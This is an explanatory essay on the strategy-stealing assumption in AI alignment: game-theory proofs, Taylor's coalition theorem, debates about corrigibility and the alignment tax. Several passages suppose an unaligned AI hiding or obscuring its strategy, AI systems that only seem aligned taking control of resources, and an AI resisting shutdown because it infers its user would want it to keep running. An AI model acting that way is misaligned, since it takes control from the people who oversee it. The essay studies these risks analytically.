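# The strategy-stealing assumption: whether people with aligned AI can keep their share of the future while they decide what they want

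## What the assumption says and what problem it answers

The strategy-stealing assumption is, roughly, the claim that people with capable AI on their side could copy whatever an AI with its own goals and similar resources might do to gain influence over the long-run future, and do it about as well. Paul Christiano, then working on AI safety at OpenAI, named the assumption and cautiously defended it in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), where "stealing" only means copying.

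The assumption addresses the worry that not knowing what they want puts people at a serious disadvantage in a contest over the future with an AI that has a simple goal. Writers on AI risk often use the example of an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It can judge every plan by how many paperclips result, and it can start work at once. People disagree about what a good future would contain, they change their minds, and most have no settled opinion on questions such as what to do with a distant galaxy. If this is a real disadvantage, people face a hard choice as AI grows more powerful. They can settle their ultimate values in a hurry and build them into their machines, mistakes included, or they can take their time and lose ground to machines that already have fixed goals.

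Christiano replies that for a long while both sides need much the same things. An AI that wants to make paperclips first needs money, computers, energy and safety from its rivals, and so do people who want to keep their options open. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's talk *Can Goodness Compete?* (2025) illustrates this with a utilitarian, who wants as much happiness in the world as possible, competing with a paperclip maximizer. The utilitarian does everything the maximizer does until the last step, when one makes happiness and the other makes paperclips. This example doesn't cover people who have yet to decide what the resources are for, as Christiano's claim must.

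### The claim, part by part

Suppose an unaligned AI, one whose goals people do not share, controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. People might hope to end up with about 99% of the influence over the future. To see why they could, imagine them split into 99 groups that hold 1% each. If every group gathers influence as effectively as the AI does, all hundred parties should expect equal shares, so people should expect 99% in total. Christiano took this argument from Jessica Taylor, an AI safety researcher who had proved some related theorems about games.

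That argument depends on the strategy-stealing assumption. As Christiano states it, for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people can use an analogous strategy to capture a similar amount of flexible influence.

A group counts as the AI's size if it holds about as much money, land and computing power as the AI does, however many people are in it. The claim is about keeping a share, so it gives no reassurance to people who start with 1% against an AI with 99%. It also assumes that the group has AI systems roughly as capable as its rival. Carlsmith says that human labour will not be competitive in the long run, but he separates labour from the values that direct it. When parents hire a guard for their children, the guard's work serves the parents' values. People might in the same way set the goals while their AI systems earn the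 money and manage the defences. Carlsmith finds this arrangement strange in many respects, but it can keep human values competitive even though human workers are not.

An analogous strategy need not be identical. If an unaligned AI founds a profitable company and banks the profits, a group's AI can found a similar company and bank the profits for the group. If the unaligned AI starts turning farmland into paperclip factories, the group has no reason to copy it, because only the steps that bring lasting influence matter. Still, the claim is strong because it covers "any strategy". A single method of gaining influence would make it false if the method works for an unaligned AI, people cannot or will not use it, and it brings more influence than any alternative they have.

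Influence is flexible when its holder can decide later what to use it for, as with money. A machine that can only bend wire and a treaty that binds a continent to one religion for ever also give influence over the future, but neither is of much use to people who may change their minds. The claim that people can gain flexible influence answers the worry that they will lose their share of the future while they decide what they want. It is also the part of the assumption most open to doubt. A paperclip maximizer can take whatever inflexible influence is easiest to get, while people must use some of their resources to keep their options open. The strategy-stealing assumption is that this disadvantage is small.

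### Aligned, corrigible and undecided

Christiano uses "aligned" in a narrow sense. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (Christiano, 2018), an AI is aligned with a person when it is trying to do what that person wants. The definition covers the AI's motives, not its knowledge or ability. Suppose an AI buys apples because it believes its user likes them, when the user prefers oranges. The AI has made a mistake, but it is still aligned. It would also try to ask questions when the user would want it to, weighing how much the choice matters against how annoying the interruption would be. Christiano concedes that the definition is extremely imprecise, and he finds "what the person wants" even harder to pin down than "trying".

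Others use the word more broadly. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* (2019), Christiano objects to how the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group more pessimistic than he is, uses it. MIRI calls an AI aligned if it produces good outcomes when someone runs it. Building such an AI would require a fairly good idea of what a good outcome is. In Christiano's sense, an AI can be aligned with people who have no idea what a good outcome is.

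A corrigible AI keeps its users informed, in control and able to correct it. Many authors use the term for narrow behaviour such as respecting an off-switch. Christiano (2017), in *Corrigibility*, uses it more broadly for an AI that helps him find and fix his mistakes in building it, avoid unpleasant surprises, clarify his preferences, and acquire resources while he stays in effective control of them. The last two kinds of help make up almost the whole plan behind the strategy-stealing assumption.

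People cannot always tell whether they are still in control, or which resources will turn out to help them. So when Christiano answered comments on the 2019 post, he explained that by what people want, he meant their preferences on reflection. These are what people would want after thinking well and with good information, rather than what they say they want now. Several commenters found this idea hard to define.

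Deliberation is the process by which people learn, argue, reflect and change their minds about what they want. Whether it is worth waiting for depends on option value, which is what someone gains by keeping choices open until they know more. Suppose a resource has two possible uses, one worth 100 and the other worth nothing, and nobody yet knows which is which. Committing today is worth 50 on average, and waiting until they know is worth 100, so the option value is 50. Waiting would still be better if a tenth of the resource were lost, but not if rivals took more than half of it. The strategy-stealing assumption is, in effect, that the loss to rivals will be small.

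### Why anyone would believe it

Christiano (2013) described the idea before it had its name, in *Why might the future be good?*, which argued that competition need not favour the selfish in the end, contrary to a common view. Its example has one agent who wants to fill the universe with happy people and another who wants to fill it with copies of itself. If the first began by making people happy, the second would expand unchecked. So the first will gather resources too, or join with others to stop the expansion, and spend its share on happiness later. Anyone who cares about the future has reason to survive, defend themselves and acquire resources, whatever they care about in it.

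Christiano acknowledged in his 2013 essay that history does not fit this very well. Organizations that value expansion for its own sake expand aggressively, while those that would have to expand as a means to something else find it hard to do so without compromising their values. He thought this was because people and their institutions rarely reason backwards from distant goals and cannot pass their values on intact to children or new staff. He expected machines to overcome both limitations. That may be right, but it makes the argument a forecast about a kind of agent that did not exist when he wrote.

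The 2019 post also argues more generally that the very long run depends on what is physically achievable and how much weight different preferences carry. Choices made now barely affect what is achievable, since most usable resources are around distant stars. Settling space a few decades sooner would bring a little more within reach, but decades are very short compared with the time over which stars and galaxies change. Leaving human extinction aside, present choices therefore matter mainly because they shift weight from some preferences to others. Much of that weight comes from money and other resources, which serve almost any goal. An aligned AI can copy an unaligned one's way of making money exactly and put the proceeds into a different account.

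Christiano treats the assumption as a plausible default to hold while looking for the ways it fails, and does not claim to have proved it. He concludes that it "isn't really true" but is close enough to the truth for people to act on, and that they can think of the risk from AI as a collection of these failures.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has argued with Christiano about these questions for years, pointed out in the comments on the post that this is an odd status for an assumption. Dai suggested that Christiano was really recommending a goal, which was to do the work that would make the claim true. The recommendation is sound only if the work is not too hard and people who succeed at it then get most of what they want. Otherwise they might do better to seek a lead so large that they could prevent unaligned AI from arising at all, or to get the world's governments to prevent it together.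 Christiano answered that he had meant the assumption as a premise for arguments of the form "if this holds, such-and-such an AI leads to an acceptable outcome", and agreed that the research goal could use its own name. Dai seems to me to be right, at least about how people use the phrase, because a premise that Christiano himself thinks is false is mostly useful for identifying what needs to be fixed.

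### What it asks of alignment research

If the assumption is close to true, AI builders can aim for a system that understands less about human values. Christiano once believed that an AI would have to understand exactly what humans want over the very long term. By his interview with Wiblin and Harris (2019), *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message*, he had come to think that people can keep the ability to change course if an AI respects their short-term preferences well enough. Such an AI needs a decent grasp of what people mean by staying informed and in control, but it doesn't need to appreciate everything they value.

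Corrigibility is a more forgiving target than an exact copy of human values. An AI that pursues a slightly wrong copy of those values will work against its makers wherever the copy differs from what they actually value. A corrigible AI may have an equally rough model of its users' preferences, but that model still includes their preference for having it improved, so Christiano expects its errors to shrink over time. He compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine instead of on a balance beam. He calls the argument informal and simplified, and it does not cover an AI that isn't corrigible enough to begin with.

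Christiano's goal is correspondingly modest. According to AI Impacts, he would be content to leave the next generation of intelligences in about as good a position as humans were in when they built them, whereas MIRI's researchers want a guarantee that nobody ever creates unaligned intelligences.

In another respect the assumption requires more of aligned AI, which has to be competitive. A group whose AI systems are much slower or weaker than its rival's cannot match what the rival does. Researchers call the extra cost, delay or lost capability of making an AI aligned the alignment tax, and it matters a great deal whether the loss happens once or continues for ever. In the 99-to-1 case, if people lost a fifth of their resources once, they would still hold 98.8% of what remained. But if their holdings grew by 2% a year and the AI's by 3%, the AI would overtake them in less than five hundred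 years, which is very short on the timescale the argument concerns.

### Two halves of the plan

Under the plan that rests on the assumption, people first gather influence and stay safe, and later deliberate and decide what the influence is for. The assumption, as Christiano states it, covers only the first step. Dai noticed that people in the discussion, Dai included, kept shifting from this claim to a stronger one, that holding flexible influence also leads to an acceptable outcome. But people could keep 99% of the world's resources and then reason badly about what to do with them, or find that the moment for some important choice had passed while they were still thinking. Christiano shares part of this concern, and worries about people handing their resources to some unaligned AI because it seemed a good idea at the time.

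Keeping a share also doesn't protect its absolute size. Carlsmith separates failures of the assumption from contests that leave every party worse off, such as an arms race in which all sides would have preferred smaller arsenals. In such a race, people might match their rivals' moves and keep the same proportion of a shrinking total. The usual remedy is an agreement, which everyone involved has a reason to want. But when good values are themselves a disadvantage in the contest, the winning side may have no reason to agree.

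Christiano's post lists eleven ways the assumption could fail, most of them arising from some difference between people and machines that a rival could exploit. One of the eleven is that many civilizations like ours may exist inside computer simulations, so influencing how those simulations turn out could be an important part of what people and AI systems do. Christiano expects this to make good strategy very strange, but he sees no particular reason why it should favour unaligned AI, so it does not clearly break the assumption.

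## The symmetry argument and what it proves

Christiano took the word "stealing" from combinatorial game theory, the mathematics of games such as chess and go, in which two players take turns and nothing is hidden. Mathematicians use strategy-stealing arguments to show that the second player cannot have a guaranteed win. The best-known example concerns Hex, a game that Piet Hein invented in 1942 and the mathematician John Nash rediscovered at Princeton in 1948.

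Two players take turns placing stones on a rhombus-shaped board of hexagonal cells. White tries to connect the top edge to the bottom with an unbroken chain of white stones, and Black tries to connect left to right. Suppose White moves first. Lagarias and Sleator, in *Who Wins Misère Hex?*, give Nash's proof that White can always win:

1. A full board always contains a winning chain for one player or the other, so Hex has no draws. It is also finite, so one of the two players must have a strategy that wins against any play.
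2. Suppose that player is Black.
3. White puts a first stone anywhere and pretends it isn't there. When Black moves, White treats this as the opening move of the game and replies with Black's own winning strategy, reflected to suit White's edges.
4. If the strategy calls for a stone on the cell that White is pretending is empty, White plays on any other empty cell and pretends that one is empty instead.
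5. The extra stone can only help White, so White wins. But Black's strategy wins against any play, so both players win the same game, which is impossible. Black therefore has no winning strategy, and White must have one.

White never watches Black and copies what Black does. The strategy that White "steals" turns out not to exist.

The argument requires the game to be symmetric, so that each player can do whatever the other could do, with the same results. Go players break the symmetry by giving the second player points to compensate for moving second, because a first player who steals the strategy doesn't get those points. The argument also requires that an extra move never hurt. That fails in chess, where some positions leave a player with only moves that are worse than passing. Lagarias and Sleator study a reversed version of Hex in which whoever completes a chain loses, so it isn't obvious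 whether an extra stone is good or bad. The first player can win if each side of the board has an even number of cells, and the second player can win if the number is odd.

Nash's proof also doesn't show White where to move. Bodwin and Grossman (2019), in *Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive*, ask whether this is unavoidable and describe a simple case where it is. The case starts with any game without draws and adds an opening move in which the first player chooses which side to play. The first player can win the new game by choosing the right side, but finding that side means solving the original game.

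They also prove that the difficulty remains in more natural games. In one family, which includes Hex, players take turns claiming items until someone completes a winning combination, and the two players' winning combinations match. Finding a good first move in these games is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time. The proof builds a hard Hex position into a larger game so that any winning first move reveals who would win the position. Someone can therefore know that a winning strategy exists but have no practical way to find it.

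### Taylor's theorem

Hex is a winner-take-all game for two players, whereas the case of 99 groups of people and one AI has many players who divide what is at stake. For that case, Christiano relied on Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*, which uses symmetry differently.

In a unit-sum game, each of n players chooses an action without seeing what the others choose. The actions determine each player's share of a prize. The shares may also depend on a fact nobody knows, such as which source of energy will turn out to be cheapest. No share is negative, and the shares add up to one. The game is symmetric if any players who swap actions also swap shares.

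A coalition is a set of players who choose their actions together. Its policy is its rule for choosing them, which may be random. Taylor wanted to know how much of the prize a coalition can guarantee itself on average, whatever the unknown fact turns out to be.

The main result, Theorem 2, applies to a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number. If the coalition knows its opponents' policy, it has a policy that wins it at least (k − 1)/k of the prize on average. With k = 4, for example, three quarters of the players can win at least three quarters of the prize on average.

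To prove this, we can treat all the opponents as a single group of m players. They make up at most 1/k of the total, so the coalition has at least (k − 1)m players. It forms k − 1 groups of m players, and anyone left over takes some fixed action. Each of these groups then follows the opponents' policy, randomizing independently.

Now there are k groups of the same size, counting the opponents, and they all choose their actions in the same way. Swapping the opponents with any other group would leave the odds of every outcome unchanged, so all k groups expect the same share. These shares cannot add up to more than one, so the opponents get at most 1/k on average, and the coalition gets the rest.

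In Christiano's case of 99 against one, m is 1 and k is 100, so the coalition expects 99%.

Suppose every player invests in either solar power or fusion. Those who chose the source that turns out cheaper split the prize equally. If nobody chose it, all 100 players split the prize. The AI invests in solar. If the other 99 do the same, every player gets a hundredth of the prize whichever source turns out cheaper. If the other 99 all invest in fusion and solar turns out cheaper, the AI gets the whole prize.

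Taylor wanted this protection against bad guesses because people's AI systems might start with worse probability estimates than an unaligned rival. By copying the rival, they take the same gambles, so they do well whenever it does well.

The proof also requires little secrecy from the coalition. Taylor thought a small coalition could probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse, so a plan that needs 99 parties to keep a shared secret would be hard to rely on. In the proof, players coordinate their random choices only within their own group, and each group is exactly as large as the opposing side.

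However, the guarantee holds only on average. A lottery in which one of a hundred players wins everything is also a symmetric unit-sum game. A group of 99 players can expect 99% of the prize, but has a 1% chance of getting nothing. People who would accept losing 1% of the future for certain might feel very differently about a 1% chance of losing all of it.

### Sixty against forty

A smaller majority can count on much less. Sixty players facing forty can form only one group of forty to copy their opponents, with twenty players left over. That makes two matching groups, so the opponents can get up to half of the prize, and the sixty are guaranteed only half.

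In general, k is the total number of players divided by the number of opponents, rounded down. A coalition of 67 against 33 can secure two thirds of the prize, but 66 against 34 can secure only half. The rounding matters much less for a large majority. With 89 players against 11, the guarantee is eight ninths, or 88.9%.

No other policy would raise these guarantees. A commenter on Taylor's post first suggested that the theorem shows little more than that a majority can avoid losing a symmetric zero-sum game, where gains and losses cancel out. The commenter then realized that a majority can lose such a game and gave an example. In a simple version, five players each choose red or blue, and those who chose the less popular colour divide the prize equally. The payoffs here are rescaled so that the shares add up to one.

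Suppose two of the five players are allies, and one chooses red while the other chooses blue. If the other three all choose the same colour, the ally on the opposite colour wins everything. If they split two and one, the less popular colour has one player from each side, so each side gets half. The other three can therefore never get more than half, even if they see the allies' choices before making their own.

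In the same game with forty colours, forty opponents can limit sixty players to half of the prize by each taking a different colour. The sixty have enough players to add one to every colour but not two, so the least popular colours have at most one of the sixty alongside one opponent.

In the five-player game, two of the three coalition members could also desert the third. If they choose one colour each, as the opposing pair does, each pair gets half and the deserted player gets nothing. Taylor's theorem covers the coalition's total, not how its members divide it. "People" in Christiano's example are a coalition of this kind, and some of them might do better by leaving it.

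Taylor's Theorem 1 shows that a coalition with less than half of the players has no useful guarantee that holds in every game, though it might do well in a particular one. Suppose every player names a whole number from 1 to 1,000, and those who named the most popular number divide the prize. A majority can secretly pick a number at random and have all its members name it. Each outsider then has one chance in a thousand of naming the same number, so the outsiders together expect at most a thousandth of the prize. With more numbers to choose from, they expect even less.

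### What the proof takes for granted

The most important premise is symmetry, which means that a group of people and an AI of the same size can do the same things with the same results. This is very nearly the strategy-stealing assumption itself, so Taylor's theorem cannot be evidence for it. The theorem shows what would follow for a large majority if the assumption were true.

Taylor's kind of symmetry is also stricter than it sounds. Suppose five people each pick a partner, and anyone who isn't part of a mutual pair pays a dollar to each of the others. The game looks the same to all five, but player 1 can pick player 2 as a partner and player 2 can't make that same choice. Players therefore cannot simply swap actions, and the proof doesn't apply.

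Many real strategies depend in this way on who uses them. Christiano mentions working mainly with people who share one's values. Others can copy this only if their own values are at least as common, so a minority can't copy it from a majority. He also imagines a parliament with obscure rules that let a skilled member advance one set of values and no other. People with different values couldn't copy those moves. They might keep the option of setting up a fairer parliament, but Christiano isn't sure that even this would be enough.

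The proof still works with moderate asymmetry. If the opponents expect up to c times as much as each group that copies them, the same reasoning limits them to c/(c + k − 1) of the prize. In the 99-to-1 case, an AI twice as effective as each of its imitators could expect just under 2% instead of 1%. It would need to be 99 times as effective to expect half. With sixty players against forty, opponents who were twice as effective could expect two thirds. Because the game happens only once, c has to include the cumulative effect of any advantage, such as slightly faster growth.

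The game must also be unit-sum, meaning that the players divide a prize whose size neither fighting nor cooperation can change. Wei Dai has questioned this premise with two examples. In the first, a player surrenders because the other would rather risk ruin for both. In the second, two parties use up half of what they own in a race for a second galaxy.

The coalition has to know its opponents' policy before it acts. A commenter on Christiano's post imagined two cowboys with equally quick reflexes, one of whom plans to win their duel by copying the other. By the time he sees that the winning strategy is to shoot first, it is too late. Another commenter replied that the assumption is that if one side has a good strategy, a strategy about as good exists for the other, which doesn't mean copying an opponent move by move. That answers the objection logically, but the cowboy still has to find his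 strategy before the duel begins. Taylor's theorem is more practical than Nash's proof in this respect because it gives the coalition an explicit recipe, though somebody has to supply the opponents' policy.

Sometimes the coalition can do without copying. A symmetric game with a finite number of actions always has a symmetric equilibrium, in which all players use the same policy and none can gain by switching to another. If 99 of a hundred players adopt that policy, the remaining player cannot expect more than a hundredth of the prize, whatever it does. But the equilibrium depends on how likely each possibility for the unknown fact is, so the coalition needs good estimates of those probabilities, which copying did not require. It also has to work out the equilibrium.

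Communication may allow a coalition to do better than this. *Synchronous vs. asynchronous coalitions in multiplayer games, with applications to guts poker* (Buck, Babyak and colleagues, 2024) studies symmetric games in which everyone else joins forces against one player. The coalition's best result with full communication is at least as good as its best result with partial communication, which is at least as good as what it gets if everyone plays the symmetric equilibrium.

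Knowing a policy is still not enough if people cannot adapt it to their own circumstances, which Taylor calls a major problem. Players in the theorem choose from the same list of actions, but in the real world the best way to gain resources depends on things like location. If an AI in Iceland gets rich from geothermal power, a group in the Sahara gains nothing by drilling for steam and should perhaps build solar panels. Taylor suggests treating an action as a way of turning one's circumstances into a plan for gathering resources. But seeing what someone does in one place doesn't necessarily show what the same method would lead them to do elsewhere, and Taylor left this problem for further work.

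The proof also assumes that every player wants only the largest possible share. People want many other things, so they may turn down a strategy they are able to copy.

In a comment on the post, Lukas Finnveden, a researcher who works on risks from AI, sorted nine of Christiano's eleven failures into three groups. They arise because some goals make it easier to gather influence, because the real contest isn't zero-sum, or because people want things besides influence. These groups match three of the premises. For the other two premises, the table uses difficulties that Taylor and the commenters raised.

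| Premise | What breaks it |
|---|---|
| Symmetry | Goals that are easy to check make it easier to build AI systems and institutions, and simple goals make it easier to cooperate. Some values need living people to interpret them, and some are easier to argue for. |
| Unit sum | Some parties can threaten to destroy the prize, or actively want others to have less. Small groups can leave the cost of shared safety to larger ones. |
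| Knowledge of the opponents' policy | An AI may hide its strategy, or use one that people cannot understand. |
| Translation | A strategy may depend on the AI's location or on abilities that people lack. |
| Everyone wants only a larger share | People also want to stay alive, stay in touch with the world and use some of their resources now. |

Some failures belong in two rows. For example, having to keep people alive makes it harder to gather influence for them, and people also want to stay alive for its own sake. Finnveden left out both changes in values between generations and the possibility that many civilizations exist inside simulations.

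### Whether the assumption makes a good default

*Disentangling Perspectives On Strategy-Stealing in AI Safety* (2021), a post written for a training programme in alignment research, argues that Taylor's theorems give little support to Christiano's use of the assumption as a default. According to the post, Theorem 1 covers only a very specific type of game, and Theorem 2 requires a coalition of a certain size that already knows the other players' strategies. The criticism of Theorem 2 is fair, but the criticism of Theorem 1 misses that theorem's purpose, since Taylor needed only one suitable game to show that minorities have no general guarantee.

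The post also argues that the real contest is probably nowhere near symmetric. A very capable AI might do things that no group of people can, and it might deceive people about its plans. Making the assumption true would then require solving most of what people usually call the alignment problem, so the post concludes that dividing up the problem this way has little benefit.

It does find some use for the underlying intuition. Contests are often decided by a single resource that everyone knows how to gather. In StarCraft, a computer strategy game whose sides have quite different abilities, players generally expect the side with the larger income to win in the long run. If influence over the future works like this, people don't need to match every move an AI makes.

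A commenter on the 2021 post accepted that people would keep their share if the assumption held, but thought it was far from true. The commenter argued that unaligned AIs could start wars or pandemics that would hurt people much more than machines. People would also argue among themselves and respect laws and taboos, and their aligned AIs might be less capable because of the precautions that keep them safe. The commenter would have ended Christiano's post by calling the assumption "more-or-less totally false" and a waste of time. Another reader found it odd that Christiano listed so many serious failures and still concluded that the assumption was mostly true.

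The argument started again when Dai complained that the idea was too influential among AI safety researchers, given that the world obviously isn't zero-sum. Someone else added that people often cite it as though it were a theorem, although Christiano had been hesitant about it from the start. Someone replied that people who bring up the assumption usually want to know exactly why it fails in a given situation and how much the failure matters, rather than taking it for granted. The same person counted only two of Christiano's eleven failures as violations of unit sum, so the fact that the world isn't zero-sum doesn't account for most of the list. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, defended a conditional version, arguing that once people have almost completely solved alignment, the contest is mostly unit-sum for anyone who cares mainly about resources in the long run, with a few notable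 exceptions.

Dai and the others are right that no theorem establishes the assumption. It also seems defensible as a way to find and measure failures, because the size of a failure matters a great deal when people start with a large majority. If poor coordination made each of the 99 groups 10% less effective than the AI, the AI could expect at most about 1.1% of the prize. The critics rarely estimate the effects of the failures they list.

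But measuring the failures one at a time could understate their combined effect. A single twofold advantage raises the AI's limit only from 1% to 2%. If ten such advantages multiplied together, the AI would be 1,024 times as effective as each group of people, and its limit would be 91%. Nobody in these exchanges estimated how much the failures on Christiano's list would compound.

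## How an aligned AI could match strategies nobody shows it

An unaligned AI has good reason to hide its plans, so people who could only copy what they saw would soon fall behind. Wei Dai raised this worry in the comments on Christiano's post, saying that a rival might follow a long-term strategy that people's AI systems never observe or that nobody on the human side can understand. Christiano replied that he imagined the aligned AI finding an equally good strategy by using whatever procedure the rival had used, not by watching the rival. Dai thought "strategy matching" would have been a better name than "strategy stealing".

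This deals with secrecy, but it loses the protection against bad guesses that copying offers in Taylor's theorem. If the aligned AI misjudges which energy source will be cheapest, its users bear the loss, so it has to predict about as well as its rival.

### Planning without a final goal

Dai also doubted that the two searches could be the same. An AI that wants paperclips can count them, but an aligned AI whose users haven't decided what they want has nothing comparable to count. Dai asked whether the aligned AI would plan for paperclips and then convert the result, or plan for influence from the start.

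In the second approach, which Christiano chose, the AI looks for a strategy that is good for its user. Even if it understood nothing about the user, it could still look for a strategy that helps with a wide variety of long-term goals. Christiano expects an AI that understands something about its user to do at least as well.

Keeping influence flexible still means giving up some gains. Suppose a steel mill would bring a paperclip maximizer 100 units of what it needs, and a power station would bring 90. People who may never want much steel would choose the power station, which is useful for nearly anything, and fall a tenth behind on that decision. The assumption holds if most of the valuable early investments are, like the power station, useful for nearly any goal.

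### What "short-term" has to mean

Christiano had described a corrigible AI as one that serves its users' short-term preferences, and Dai could not see how such an AI would keep up with one that plans decades ahead. People make many mistakes that an ideal strategist would not. An AI that respects those mistakes will do worse than one that understands its user's real goals and pursues them directly, and unaligned AIs would take advantage of this weakness. Failing to understand a subtle strategy is one of these mistakes, so an AI that took only the steps its user understood could never match a strategy beyond human understanding.

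Christiano replied that by a short-term preference he meant something like "make me money, and make sure I stay in control of the company and its profits", or better still, a request for flexible influence to use later. The user has this wish now, and the AI is free to choose how to fulfil it. Christiano did not mean an instruction to start a car company because car companies are profitable.

Dai pointed out that Christiano's earlier essays used much more modest examples, such as an AI that learns its user is trying to arrange an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. An AI that only handles requests like this is easy to trust but won't be competitive. Dai suspected that the vagueness of "short-term" let Christiano think of narrow wishes when he argued that his AI would be safe and broad ones when he argued that it would be competitive.

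Christiano defended the narrow designs as parts of a training method, not finished products. In this method, which he calls iterated distillation and amplification, a person works with many copies of an AI to make better decisions than the person or a single copy could alone. The developers then train a new AI to reproduce those decisions quickly, and repeat the process with the new AI. Learning narrow preferences is one way to train the new AI. The final AI would have learned from a system smarter than itself, whose judgements about resources reflect everything an unaligned AI knows about those resources. Christiano agreed that an agent trained only on narrow preferences would probably not be both aligned and competitive.

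He added that he meant preferences on reflection. A preference can be both short-term and reflective, as a chess program shows. The program can guess at its next move in an instant, and it may choose a different one after searching through millions of continuations, but both are choices about the next move. Likewise, a user's short-term preference on reflection is what the user would want the AI to do next if the user had thought about it for a very long time.

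Issa Rice listed six ways a preference could be short or long and asked Christiano which he meant.

| What varies | Short | Long | Christiano's meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | The near future | The distant future | Short |
| What the AI evaluates | The next action | Progress towards an open-ended goal | Short |
| Reflection | What the person thinks now | What the person would think after long reflection | Long |
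| Search | A limited search for ways to satisfy the preference | A search that finds surprising ways | Neither: this is about how capable the AI is |
| Target | "Whatever the user wants", under that description | The particular things the user wants | Neither: a separate distinction |
| Explanation | The person can understand the reasons unaided | The person can evaluate them with help from AI | Neither: he doesn't use the word this way |

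Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, objected to the first row. He argued that people like the taste of junk food, even on reflection, and avoid it only because of its later effects, so an AI that served only their preferences about the near future would give them junk food. Christiano replied that people rank near-term outcomes partly by their later consequences, so these preferences already include concern for health. Most of Christiano's examples are about control, knowledge and resources, which people want mainly for what comes afterwards.

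Dai tried to summarize the idea as one procedure. The AI learns from a real person how that person would want to deliberate. It then predicts how a hypothetical evaluator who had deliberated that way would judge proposals, perhaps with help from other AI systems, and takes an action whose explanation the evaluator would accept. Dai still couldn't tell whether this evaluator was the user, a supervisor guessing what the user wants, or something no longer recognizably human.

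### The price of acting on reflection

The reflective reading makes the AI more competitive, but it could make an off-switch less reliable. Dai noticed that an AI serving its user's preferences on reflection might resist being switched off if it concluded that the user would, after enough thought, want it to keep running. Christiano accepted that people might, on reflection, prefer an AI that isn't corrigible. He suggested that developers may want to enforce corrigibility anyway, as a safeguard.

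Rice also worried that an AI that follows the reflective version of its user will often displease the actual user, because people reflect expecting to change their minds. Christiano answered that he meant people's actual preferences, and that some ideal process of reflection is only the best way he knows to capture them. That process could fail, for instance if the person it produced was selfish and opposed to what the original person valued.

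Dai thought this left too much for the AI to get right. Besides learning that its user wants to stay in control, it has to learn how the user would want to reflect and start from an accurate picture of the user's mind. A mistake about either of these last two could lead it to conclude wrongly that the user would not want control. Christiano agreed that the AI must still be trying to do the right thing, and said that if such plans failed, he expected the main reason to be that it wasn't.

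Dai's remaining objection concerned resources whose value people don't recognize, such as a strategic location, a good reputation or a technology that takes decades to develop. Christiano thought a general argument would be enough, because if users expect that what other agents are gathering will prove more useful, their AI serves them better by gathering the same things. Dai answered that someone playing chess against a superhuman program can see that it is getting better positions, but can respond only by handing every move to another program that plays directly to win.

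The chess analogy makes handing strategy to an AI look safer than it would be. Both players know what checkmate is, so anyone can check afterwards whether the program won. Users who ask an AI to gain influence they can direct later have to rely on it for the strategy and, in part, for judging whether they are still in control. Dai seems right that a competitive AI can't wait for people to understand every move. Christiano's reply therefore works only if "gain influence and ask me later" is simple enough for the AI to interpret correctly without that supervision.

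### Knowing a strategy and being able to use it

In *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing*, alignment researcher Mark Xu distinguishes two reasons why copying might fail. People may not understand what an AI is doing, or they may understand it but be unable to do it themselves.

Xu imagines a hedge fund that has a million dollars and accidentally gives $100,000 of it to a competitor. Like the 99 groups in Christiano's example, the fund could divide its remaining $900,000 among nine smaller funds that invest as the competitor does, and expect to keep about 90% of the combined money. But it can't copy the competitor's methods if they are secret, or if they involve training a machine-learning model on old market data and the fund has no engineers who can build one.

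Detailed knowledge and skill can each make up for a lack of the other. If the fund obtained the competitor's code and data, it could run the same model without hiring anyone. A very competent fund may need no plan more detailed than "do whatever makes the most money". Christiano's proposal relies on skill, because his aligned AI knows nothing about the rival's plan but is good enough to find its own. Xu is more interested in knowledge. He sees interpretability research, the study of what happens inside AI models, as a way for people to learn an AI's strategies in enough detail to use them.

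Some strategies would be useless to people even with perfect knowledge and skill. For example, a paperclip maximizer might gain power by killing everyone, but people can't. In *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing*, Xu proposes copying the thinking that produced the plan rather than the plan itself, which is close to Christiano's idea of a shared search. The same thinking might still find a stronger plan for an unaligned AI than for people, because the AI has more options.

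### Failed alignment and the alignment tax

All of this assumes people have an aligned AI to search for strategies. Christiano lists the failure of this assumption first and considers it the most important. If every sufficiently smart AI wanted to fill the universe with paperclips, building one would be an excellent strategy for anyone who wanted paperclips, and nobody with other goals could copy it. A milder problem arises if AI can be aligned but serves some goals better than others.

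Failed alignment also undermines the assumption that people start with 99% of resources and unaligned AI with 1%. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, commented that people who had solved alignment, held 99% of resources and weren't fighting each other would probably keep their share. But he worried mostly about worlds where people hadn't solved alignment and deployed unaligned AI anyway. If people hand their companies and power grids to AI systems that only seem aligned, they still own those resources but no longer control them. The unaligned side could then gain a majority without outcompeting anyone.

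Even if alignment succeeds, it can put aligned AI at too great a disadvantage. This disadvantage, called the alignment tax, includes the time developers spend on safety tests before a release, the computing power that monitoring uses, and any tasks an aligned model does worse or refuses to do. Xu compares the technical side of AI safety to making clean energy cheap. Laws can forbid pollution, but fewer people want to pollute if the clean alternative costs the same. If the alignment tax were close to zero, most people would choose aligned AI without any law, and the few who didn't would gain little.

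A delay is the easiest part of the tax to estimate. Suppose the resources that AI brings in double every year. If everyone on the human side starts six weeks late and then grows as fast as the rival, they end up with about 8% less than they otherwise would. In the 99-to-1 case, that raises the unaligned AI's expected share from 1% to about 1.08%. This estimate is too optimistic if a head start also makes the rival grow faster, as it might when AI systems improve their successors.

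An unaligned AI might face a similar alignment tax. If it builds a more capable successor, it has to make sure the successor shares its goals, and this may be hard for it too. How much the tax disadvantages people therefore depends on whether their goals are harder to pass on than the unaligned AI's.

### How far today's models can be trusted with the job

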